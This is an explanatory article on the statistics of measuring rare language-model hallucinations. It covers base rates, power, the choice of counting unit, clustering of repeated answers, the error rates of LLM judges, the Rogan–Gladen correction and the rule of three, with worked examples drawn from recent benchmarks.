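# Statistical Power in Studies of Rare Hallucinations by Language Models

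## Hallucinations, base rates and statistical power

A hallucination is language-model output that presents something false, or something its source does not support, as true. Examples include an invented package name in code and a peer-review objection to a claim the paper never makes. Hallucination rates vary enormously by task, and on some tasks the better models now hallucinate rarely. This makes it harder for researchers to measure how often a model hallucinates, or to test whether a warning signal catches it when it does. They learn mostly from the failures, and a study with hundreds of prompts may produce only two or three. Statistical power is the standard measure researchers use to judge, before collecting data, whether a study of a given size could answer its question.

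### The basic terms

Suppose a researcher checks a model's answers to 200 prompts, and 1% of all answers to prompts of this kind contain a hallucination. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of units in the target population that contain a hallucination, here 1%. The researcher does not know the base rate and sees only the sample, which contains 200 × 0.01 = 2 hallucinated answers on average. If hallucinations occur independently across answers, the chance of seeing none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of seeing exactly one hallucinated answer is about 27%, as is the chance of seeing exactly two.

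A null hypothesis is the statement that a researcher tries to reject. Here it might be a developer's assurance that the hallucination rate is no higher than 1%. The significance level is the highest risk the researcher will accept of rejecting a true null hypothesis, by convention 5%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below the significance level. With 200 prompts, this requires at least six failures. At a true rate of 1%, six or more failures occur in 1.6% of studies, while five or more occur in 5.2%, just over the significance level.

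Power is the probability that a study meets its pre-set criterion for a claim when the effect has a stated size. If the model's true rate were 3%, three times what the developer promised, the count would reach six in only 56% of such studies. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For this design, it is a rate of about 3.9%. Power also depends on the claim being tested. One verified failure is enough to show that the model hallucinates at all, and the same 200 prompts have a power of 87% for that claim if the true rate is 1%.

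A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated studies. For two failures in 200, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the upper end is about thirty times the lower.

Pre-registration means filing a dated record of the question, the sample, the unit of counting and the criterion before collecting data, which guards against choosing the analysis after seeing the results. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), when OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, a note on the scores disclosed that they were "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much the model reasons. Disclosure helps, but choosing the best run can still change the result a great deal when failures are few. If the researcher ran the 200 prompts at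 five settings, with a true rate of 1% at each, and published the best run, the chance of publishing a perfect score would rise from 13% to 51%, assuming the runs are independent.

### Rarity depends on the task

*HalluHard*, a February 2026 benchmark by Fan, Delsad and colleagues, gives good reason not to treat a model's hallucination rate as a fixed property. They wrote 950 starting questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and had a second language model add two follow-up questions to each, making conversations of three turns. The instructions required citations for factual claims. A judge, meaning a language model used to label outputs, then looked up the sources and checked whether each cited work existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

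The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated at an average rate of 30.2%. Without web search, the rate was 60.0% for the same model and 71.8% for GPT-5.

To limit cost, the researchers ran only 100 of the starting questions in each of the first three domains and drew five claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims per domain. In coding, they used all 200 questions and labelled whole responses instead of claims. The headline figure is the unweighted mean of the four domain rates, three of them per claim and one per response. It measures whether content is supported rather than whether it is true, so a correct statement attached to a non-existent reference counts as a hallucination. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported the result as "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases", which replaces claims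 and responses with "cases" and unsupported content with incorrect content.

Fan and colleagues designed *HalluHard* to be difficult because models were making too few errors on older tests. They note that the GPT-5 family hallucinates at a rate of around 1% on LongFact, a set of long-form questions on well-documented topics, even without browsing. The same family fails on most claims in *HalluHard*. The two benchmarks use different judges and rules, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the task alone. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the task. The researchers wrote 350 short questions and, for artworks and research papers, used identical templates to ask about obscure real items and invented ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and hallucinate on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear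 in the training data just enough to prompt a guess.

Hallucination rates also vary widely within a single benchmark. *HalluWorld* (2026), a controlled benchmark that defines hallucination against a reference world, includes results for its 12 hardest settings, chosen because at least five models hallucinated at least 20% of the time in each. Even in these settings, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's o3 model ranged from 0% in two of them to 31.2% in another. A researcher who tested o3 in only one setting could therefore have greatly misjudged how often it hallucinates in the others.

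*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani), which is close in size to the running example, asks 204 questions about a metric that the document given to the model does not contain, to see whether the model fabricates evidence for it. In the version updated on 4 August 2026, Claude Fable 5, run as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. If every question counts equally, those scores correspond to zero, about four and about 38 failures, so the choice of model plainly matters too. A perfect score on 204 questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would achieve one about 13% of the time.

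Public leaderboards show the same spread, though they do not all measure the same thing. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 28% by the firm's own measure. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) puts Google's model first on the revised version 1.1, with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. That index covers knowledge as well as hallucination, so it does not give a base rate. At the other end of the spread, Vectara replaced the original dataset for its long-running hallucination leaderboard after top models scored too closely for the test to separate them well.

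A published hallucination rate is only a rough guide for planning a study. The number of failures to expect depends on the rate for the model and prompts being studied, counted in the study's own unit, so a pilot on the actual task is more useful than a leaderboard result from a different task.

### Rate claims and detector claims

The *HalluHard* figures depend on a judge, which is itself a hallucination detector. "Detecting hallucinations" can therefore refer to two kinds of claim. A rate claim is that a model hallucinates, that its hallucination rate is above or below some value, or that the rate differs between two conditions. A detector claim is that a tool's score or label distinguishes hallucinated outputs from sound ones.

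A claim about the hallucination rate uses every checked output. If 198 of 200 answers are sound, those 198 are evidence that the rate is low. A claim about a detector depends on both its specificity and its sensitivity. The 198 sound answers allow a reasonable estimate of specificity, the share of sound outputs that the detector leaves unflagged. But sensitivity, the share of hallucinations that it flags, has to be estimated from the other two answers alone. If the detector catches both, its estimated sensitivity is 100%, with an exact 95% interval from 16% to 100% (arithmetic). A detector that misses most hallucinations could also produce that result. Only a sample with more hallucinations would narrow the interval, because sound answers don't count toward sensitivity.

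Fan and colleagues used far more data to estimate hallucination rates than to check their judge. The rates are based on up to 1,500 claims per domain, but the check used a little over 120 claims, from 10 responses in the research domain. Two postgraduate students labelled the claims over about ten hours. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for a rival judge built on OpenAI's web search. That three-point lead amounts to about four claims, so the ranking of the two judges is uncertain. Overall agreement also does not distinguish missed hallucinations from false alarms.

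In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own biography, where he could recognise every error, and also tested language models as judges of the answers. As judges, frontier models reached an F1 score of 0.93, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. Vectara's original leaderboard, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, has tracked hallucination rates since 2023 using the company's own detection model, so the accuracy of its rates depends on the accuracy of that model.

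A detector must be more accurate when the base rate of hallucination is low. If a model hallucinates in half its claims, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of sound claims barely changes the measured rate. In the running example, where the true rate is 1%, the same detector would raise about four false alarms alongside the two real failures, and the measured rate would be about 3%.

### Error bars in evaluation practice

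The tools for handling this uncertainty are old, but evaluators of language models have been slow to use them. Chandrahas (2026) sketches the history in *evalci*, a paper on a software library for this purpose. Dror and colleagues found in 2018 that papers on language processing often ignored significance tests or misapplied them. In 2020, Card and colleagues showed that many standard test sets were underpowered, meaning they were too small to reliably detect the effects that papers claimed. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) then set out formulas for standard errors and power in model evaluations. Miller pointed out that repeated answers to the same question are not independent. Standard errors that account for this clustering can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

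In *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues give no confidence intervals in their main table of hallucination rates and say the number of claims makes the estimate reliable. If the 1,500 claims were independent, a rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. But the claims are clustered, with as many as 15 from one conversation, and the researchers found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first turn reappeared later. If the claims in each conversation were either all correct or all hallucinated, there would be only 100 independent units and the margin would be about 9 points. The real margin presumably lies between the two. Hallucinations were common even allowing for the larger margin, but close comparisons are less certain. In legal cases, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking, both with web search, had rates of 33.0% and 35.6%, a difference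 that would not be statistically significant even with the smaller margin.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026 as report AI 800-3. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

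In the running example, one model might fail every time on two of the 200 prompts and never on the rest, while another might fail 1% of the time on each prompt. On every rerun of the same prompts, the first model fails twice, while the second model's count varies. But on 200 new prompts drawn from a population where both models fail at 1% overall, each has a 13% chance of no failures (arithmetic). Most studies of rare hallucinations are meant to draw conclusions about the population, so the wider interval is the right one for them.

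To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, regressions that give each question its own difficulty. On 22 models and three benchmarks, the method produced narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions. It also splits the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the publication, gives the example of two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. Results on logic puzzles were less consistent from one attempt to the next, while results on table problems varied more between questions. A score of 83% leaves plenty of errors from which to estimate this split, but two failures in 200 provide almost no information about it.

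Chandrahas compared all 36 pairs of nine models using their published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons. Simple arithmetic shows that all three would have been significant at the 5% level without the correction. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Only their total scores were public, so he could not match the models question by question. Doing so would probably have made the comparison more precise, so he treats three as an upper bound on the number of nonsignificant gaps between neighbours.

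Those gaps were doubtful even with 14,042 questions. *HALC-Bench* has only 204, and of its top two models, one fails about four questions and the other fails none. An exact test calculated from these counts gives a p-value of about 0.12, before any correction for the other models in the table.

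## What counts as one genuine failure episode

That p-value is valid only if the four failures are independent and all four are real. Studies of rare hallucinations often violate both conditions. A model that hallucinates once on a prompt tends to do so again on the same prompt, so ten failures may be one problem seen ten times. And when failures are rare, most of a judge's flags can be false alarms.

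A genuine failure episode is one verified hallucination that the model produced itself, counted in a unit that the researcher fixes in advance. Some researchers test hallucination detectors by inserting errors into sound text. Researchers can't use these planted errors to estimate how often the model fails, and the errors may be easier or harder to detect than the model's own.

### Claims, responses, conversations and prompts

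Suppose a model answers 200 prompts in conversations of four turns each, and each response contains ten factual claims. A checker finds two bad responses, in different conversations. One gets a date wrong. The other cites a court case that doesn't exist and makes four more false claims about it. The failure rate is 0.3% if the unit is the claim (6 of 2,000), 1% if it is the response (2 of 200), and 4% if it is the conversation (2 of 50).

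| Unit | Failures | Units checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 6 | 2,000 | 0.3% |
| Response | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| Conversation | 2 | 50 | 4% |

All three rates are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would have a very different impression of the model from one who saw only the last. Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the failures cluster. If false claims occurred independently at a rate of 0.3%, about 3% of the ten-claim responses would contain at least one. Here only 1% do, because five of the six false claims are in a single response.

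The unit should depend on the decision the study is meant to inform. An error rate per claim suits an editor who wants to know how much of a text needs correcting, but software that splits background sentences into more claims will lower the rate even if the text is unchanged. An error rate per response suits a user whom any single error would mislead. Longer responses have more room for error, though, so comparing a terse model with a wordy one partly measures length. When an agent carries out a task over many turns, one early error can spoil everything after it, so the conversation is the more natural unit. A study of a detector should use whatever unit the detector scores.

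The researcher also needs a rule for errors that spread. In *HalluHard*, some incorrect references from a first turn reappeared later in the conversation. It is sensible to count an error that only repeats or builds on an earlier one as part of the same episode. By that rule, the invented court case and the four claims about it are one episode, so the six false claims above count as two episodes.

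A prompt can also be the unit when the model answers it several times, but the researcher then has to decide when a prompt counts as failed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) covers the factual benchmarks SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and two mathematics sets. For questions posed in several variations, it reports the share that the model gets right on at least one variation and the share that it gets right on all of them. The corresponding failure rates are the share that the model gets wrong on every variation and the share that it gets wrong on at least one.

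The "at least once" rate grows with the number of attempts. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 1% of their answers. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt. Model B fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. The expected share of prompts with at least one failure, calculated from these rates, is as follows.

| Answers per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
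| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.0% |

One study could correctly report that 1% of prompts made model A hallucinate and another that 63% did, because they used different numbers of answers per prompt. That number is therefore part of the definition of the unit.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a model may sometimes fail on a prompt even if no failures have been observed. If a model hallucinates on a prompt one time in ten, five answers will all be free of hallucinations 59% of the time.

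### Why ten answers to one prompt are not ten observations

After model B fails once on a prompt, the chance that its next answer to that prompt also fails rises from 1% to 50%. Statisticians measure this tendency with the intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 0 when the chance of failure is the same for every prompt and 1 when all answers to a prompt have the same outcome.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work through the consequences for coding tests, and the mathematics is the same for hallucinations. Each prompt has its own failure probability. Let B be the variance of those probabilities between prompts, and W the average variance within a prompt, from one answer to the next. With N prompts and m answers to each, the variance of the measured rate is

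(B + W/m) / N

More answers per prompt shrink W/m but leave B untouched, and only more prompts reduce both. A researcher who pools all the answers as if they were independent would use (B + W) / (N × m) instead, which is too small. Since ρ = B / (B + W), dividing the first expression by the second gives

1 + (m − 1)ρ

This is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective number.

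Model B, for example, has a failure probability of 0.5 on 2% of prompts and 0 elsewhere, so B = 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01² = 0.0049 and W = 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, which makes ρ almost exactly 0.5. With ten answers per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. If the researcher uses 550 prompts, the 5,500 answers will contain about 55 failures, which carry as much information as about 10 independent ones. This is because only about 11 of the 550 prompts produce failures, and each accounts for about five. The margin of error on the 1% rate is about 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.26 if the answers are pooled as though they were independent. If the researcher had instead used 5,500 different prompts once each, all 55 failures would have counted as independent.

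The same formula applies to claims within a conversation. The margin of error on the *HalluHard* rate of 30% is between 2.3 and 9 percentage points. If each conversation had 15 claims with a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be about 6.6 points.

Zhou and colleagues measured the correlation by running 16 models five times each on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. At the median correlation, the 55 failures above would count as only about seven independent ones. These values come from coding problems run at a temperature of 0.3, a fairly low setting for the randomness in a model's choice of words. Zhou and colleagues caution against applying the values to other settings, though their method can be used there.

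They also found that the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the same 99 problems. With intervals that allowed for clustering, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were too close to separate.

Greedy decoding is the extreme case, in which the model always takes the most probable next word fragment. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports rerunning four models this way on 6,596 wordings of school mathematics problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally in each direction. Repeating a prompt under greedy decoding therefore adds very little, but a change in 1% or 2% of outcomes is as large as the hallucination rate in many of the studies at issue here. A checker who reruns a prompt to confirm a hallucination may get a sound answer,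 and should not discard the original hallucination for that reason. The checker should verify the saved output and treat the rerun as a separate observation.

Repeats can still be worthwhile when prompts are expensive. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of answers per prompt as the square root of the product of W/B and the ratio of the cost of a prompt to the cost of an answer. When ρ is 0.5, W/B is 1, so a prompt that costs 25 times as much as an answer justifies five answers. In their setting, LeetCode's automatic judge checked each answer, but checking for hallucinations often means reading sources by hand. When checking makes up most of the cost of an answer, the best number falls towards one.

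For planning, Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating the correlation ρ from a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then computing intervals by resampling whole problems. Neither step is reliable with a handful of failures. Two failures are far too few to estimate ρ. If two of 200 prompts failed, 13% of resamples would contain neither of them, so the interval would reach zero even though the checker had verified two hallucinations. A researcher who cannot estimate ρ can still give bounds. If ρ is anywhere between 0 and 1, 55 failures from prompts with ten answers each are equivalent to between 5.5 and 55 independent ones. It also helps to report, alongside the total, how many different prompts produced a failure, because this shows whether the failures came from many prompts or a few.

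### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google and Google DeepMind, shows how much the unit used to count failures matters for strong models. It tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people can solve. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions.

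Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Family pass@4 measures whether a model can solve a family's task at least once, and family pass⁴ measures whether it succeeds consistently across repeated runs and the family's related prompts. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Their failure rate is therefore about 3% when counted per answer and about 14% when counted per family.

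Independent failures would have produced a worse figure than the 14%. If consistent success means 16 correct answers, four to each of the four prompts, a model that was right 98% of the time and failed independently would get through only 72% of families without a mistake. That is below the score of the weakest of the top five, so the failures must have been concentrated in fewer families.

The same figures give a rough idea of the design effect. At 3% per answer, 136 families with 16 answers each would produce about 65 failures, and 14% of families is about 19. A beta-binomial model, the usual simple model for clustered failures, fits those two numbers with a correlation of about 0.3 within families. The design effect is then nearly 6, so the 65 failures carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. This estimate uses published averages and assumes 16 answers per family, so it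 indicates only the likely scale of the problem.

Neither the 3% nor the 14% is a base rate for easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a seed question, which they kept only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four attempts. If each of the 20 attempts had an independent 1% chance of failing, a question would pass this filter 18% of the time. At a 20% chance, it would pass 99% of the time. They also selected for "shock value", meaning a failure had to look absurd for such a capable model. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, so additions to the set will have a similar slant.

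That selection suits the benchmark's purpose of exposing unreliability. A hallucination study could use the same design to collect more failures per prompt, but it would need a separate random sample of ordinary prompts to estimate how often they happen. It would also need different questions, because 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting mugs, which are very different from inventing a court case.

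### How a good judge produces mostly false alarms

A judge usually does the first round of labelling, and some of the failures it reports are not real. The discussion so far has assumed that every reported failure is real.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them contain a hallucination. The judge catches 90% of the hallucinations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of the sound outputs (a specificity of 98%).

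| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 2.9% of outputs, nearly three times the true hallucination rate, and 198 of its 288 flags (69%) are false. Most flags are false because sound outputs far outnumber hallucinations. On a task where the model hallucinated 30% of the time, only 5% of the same judge's flags would be false.

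Mistakes of this kind distort the results even more in a study of a detector. If a researcher treated the 288 flags as confirmed hallucinations and used them to test a second detector, a perfect one would appear to miss 69% of them. A poor detector that made the same mistakes as the judge could score higher than the perfect one.

Human checkers also make mistakes, such as marking a real package name as invented. But they can recheck two or three hundred flags against the sources, which is not realistic for 10,000 outputs.

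### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A researcher who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the true hallucination rate from the share of outputs the judge flags. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and medical researchers have used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for language-model judges.

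Let θ be the true hallucination rate, p the share of outputs that the judge flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Flags come from two groups, hallucinated outputs that the judge catches and sound outputs that it flags by mistake:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × θ

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

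In the example, p is 0.0288, so θ = (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01, which is the true rate of 1%.

The numerator is the share of flagged outputs minus the judge's false-alarm rate, here 2.88% minus 2%. When hallucinations are rare, the two numbers are close, so a small error in either changes the result a lot. The researcher can measure the share of flagged outputs very precisely by running the judge on more outputs, but the false-alarm rate has to come from a calibration sample, a set of outputs labeled by both humans and the judge.

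Suppose the calibration sample contains 500 sound outputs, of which the judge wrongly flags about ten. The standard error of the specificity is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 500), or 0.63 percentage points, giving a 95% margin of about 1.2 points. Dividing by 0.88 gives a margin of about 1.4 points on the corrected rate, so the estimate is 1% plus or minus 1.4 points, even if the judge has labelled a million outputs. If the judge flagged five of the 500 sound outputs, the corrected rate would be 2.1%. If it flagged 15, the corrected rate would be −0.1%, and a count of 15 or more occurs about 8% of the time. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 3,900 human-labelled sound outputs.

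Sensitivity causes a different problem because a calibration sample contains so few real hallucinations. If it contains three, the only possible estimates of sensitivity are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. If specificity is correctly estimated at 98%, the corrected hallucination rate is 0.9% when the judge detects all three, 1.4% when it detects two, and 2.8% when it detects one. When it detects none, the formula's denominator is negative and the corrected rate is −44%. A researcher can replace a negative rate with zero, but that hides the fact that the calibration sample was too small.

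Chen and colleagues compare the correction with a newer method, prediction-powered inference. This method takes the share of outputs the judge flags and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels in the calibration sample, so it doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples its estimate has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's. A tuned version starts from the hallucination rate in the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's labels, which get more weight the better they predict the human ones. For yes-or-no labels, this version, when optimally tuned, is as precise as any estimate of this kind can be in large samples.

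The table applies their variance formulas to the running example. It assumes a calibration sample of 505 random outputs, about 500 of them sound, and an unlimited number of outputs that only the judge has labelled (arithmetic).

| Method | 95% margin on a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.41 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.25 points |
| Human labels alone, ignoring the judge | ±0.87 points |
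| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.74 points |

Ignoring the judge's labels and counting the hallucinations in the calibration sample works better than either of the first two methods. The best method narrows the margin by only about 15% compared with the human labels alone. These margins are approximate because the formulas are for large samples and the calibration sample contains only about five real hallucinations. Still, a judge of this quality adds little when it is used only to supply a number for a statistical correction.

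### A judge that caught about one failure in five

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a case in which the correction failed completely. They studied a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders, tested on simulated conversations of five to nine customer turns. An automatic gate decided whether each conversation passed, and reviewers read full transcripts to find what the gate had missed.

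In one batch, the reviewers identified nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two, a sensitivity of 22% (95% interval 6.3% to 54.7%). In another batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 separate defects, and the gate had flagged none of the conversations. The share of flagged conversations and the observed sensitivity are therefore both zero, and the specificity is 100% because a gate that flags nothing raises no false alarms. With these values, the Rogan–Gladen formula can't be used to estimate the true failure rate, because its numerator and denominator are both zero. Any true failure rate would fit the data equally well.

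Where the gate flagged something, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true rate was three to six times the reported one. If there are no false alarms, this multiplier is one divided by the sensitivity, or about 4.5 at a sensitivity of 22%. Dividing one by the ends of the interval for the sensitivity gives multipliers of 1.8 and 16, so nine recurring problems are too few to determine even the multiplier's order of magnitude.

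The labelling process as a whole missed four failures in five, although the paper's title suggests that the language model acting as judge overlooked them. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, regardless of the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, none of which the gate failed. Of the 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart, 113 were filed under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no category for such faults. A researcher who measures a judge's sensitivity from its written comments but counts failures from its final verdicts would therefore correct the count with the wrong sensitivity.

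The reviewers recorded a recurring problem only when the behaviour appeared in several conversations, types of scenario or languages. They therefore left out one-off failures, which are the most important to count in a study of rare hallucinations. The 22% refers to recurring problems and the 0% to individual defects, so Zhang and colleagues do not combine them into one figure.

The judge's sensitivity also varied with the type of failure. It did moderately well on invented statistics, which a reader can spot in a single reply, and poorly on the agent's false claims that an item was in the cart, which can only be detected by comparing turns. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses one sensitivity for all failure types. If easily detected failures make up a larger share of failures in the calibration sample than in the outputs under study, the corrected rate will be too low.

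### Checking the flags and sampling the rest

When failures are rare, the judge is more useful for sorting outputs than for measuring a rate. Researchers can check every flagged output by hand to remove false alarms, and check a random sample of the unflagged outputs to estimate how many failures the judge missed. Neither step requires estimating the judge's specificity, which caused most of the problems described above.

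In the example of 10,000 outputs, the checker reads all 288 flagged outputs and confirms 90 hallucinations, so the rate in this set is at least 0.9%. The checker then reads 500 of the 9,712 unflagged outputs. Ten of the 9,712 are hallucinated, so the sample has about a 59% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the checker can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate among the unflagged outputs is at most 0.6%, or about 58 missed hallucinations. The total for the set is then between 90 and about 148, a rate of 0.9% to 1.5%. This method requires checking 788 outputs by hand. Checking the same number at random, without a judge, would leave a margin of about 0.7 points on either side of 1%.

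The same sample also gives a lower bound on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge caught 90 hallucinations and missed at most 58, it caught at least 61% of them. Its true sensitivity is 90%, but the sample is too small to show that. The true hallucination rate among unflagged outputs is about 0.1%, and ruling out a higher rate would take a sample of about 3,000 unflagged outputs with no hallucinations.

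Each of the 500 sampled outputs represents about 19 unflagged ones, so a single hallucination in the sample adds about 19 to the estimated total and raises the upper limit on missed hallucinations from 58 to about 92. A labelling mistake can change these figures just as much, so a second person should confirm any hallucination found in the sample before counting it. It also helps if the checkers don't know which outputs the judge flagged, since knowing could bias them toward agreeing with it.

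A second check removes many suspected failures, even when the first reading was careful. In the largest batch in *Catching One in Five*, one reviewer raised suspected issues for each type of scenario and a second reviewer tried to refute them. Of the 147 issues raised, 85 survived and the second reviewer explicitly refuted 22.

Clustering affects the unflagged sample as well. If the 500 outputs were ten answers to each of 50 prompts, and the answers to a prompt were always all sound or all hallucinated, the sample would contain only 50 independent observations. Finding no hallucinations would then rule out only rates above 5.8%, almost ten times the limit for 500 different prompts.

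## Why small studies of rare failures say little

A study can find no hallucinations in 500 outputs and still miss dozens in the outputs it didn't check. The precision of a low failure rate estimate depends much more on the number of failures in the sample than on the number of outputs checked.

With n independent prompts and a true failure rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(np)). When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. This is 71% with two expected failures, 32% with ten and 10% with 100.

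Suppose three studies test 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts, and each finds three failures. Their estimates are 3%, 0.3% and 0.03%, but in all three the upper end of the exact 95% interval is about 14 times the lower end. With the extra prompts, a reader can conclude that the rate is below 1%, because the largest study's interval ends at 0.09%, but still can't tell whether the rate is nearer 0.01% or 0.08%.

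### Zero failures and the rule of three

If a study finds no failures, the measured rate is 0% and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. One prompt produces no failure with probability 1 − p, so n independent prompts produce none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

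(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. At any higher rate, more than 95% of studies of that size would have found at least one failure.

The table shows how many prompts without a hallucination are needed to rule out each of three hallucination rates, and the chance that a study of 200 prompts would find no hallucinations at each rate. Both figures are calculated.

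| Rate to rule out | Clean prompts needed, exact | Rule of three | Chance of no failures in 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 82% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | 98% |

The rule comes from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug-safety methods, traces its first discussion to 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) used it to check surgeons' claims about keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the published series he examined reported a major vascular injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. By the rule, those limits imply about 750 patients and about 25. The rule gives a slightly high limit for small samples, but even with 20 patients it gives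 15%, compared with an exact limit of 14%.

The limit assumes that the checker would have noticed a failure. In *SignalCount*, Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues (2026) apply the 90% version of the rule, 2.303/n, in a system that estimates how many database records meet a plain-language criterion. If no sampled record appears to match, the system reports an upper limit instead of a firm zero. They note that this limit holds only if every true match scores above the system's threshold. A judge that misses half of the real hallucinations doubles the limit, so 300 outputs without a flag rule out rates above 2%, not 1%. The gate in *Catching One in Five* flagged none of 100 conversations, so the rule would give a limit of 3%, but reviewers found 23 defects.

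Combining limits from separate samples also makes the result even more pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose a researcher tests 100 prompts in each of ten domains and finds no failures. Averaging the ten limits gives 3%, but applying the rule of three to all 1,000 prompts limits the average rate across the domains to 0.3%. The limit for any single domain is still 3%.

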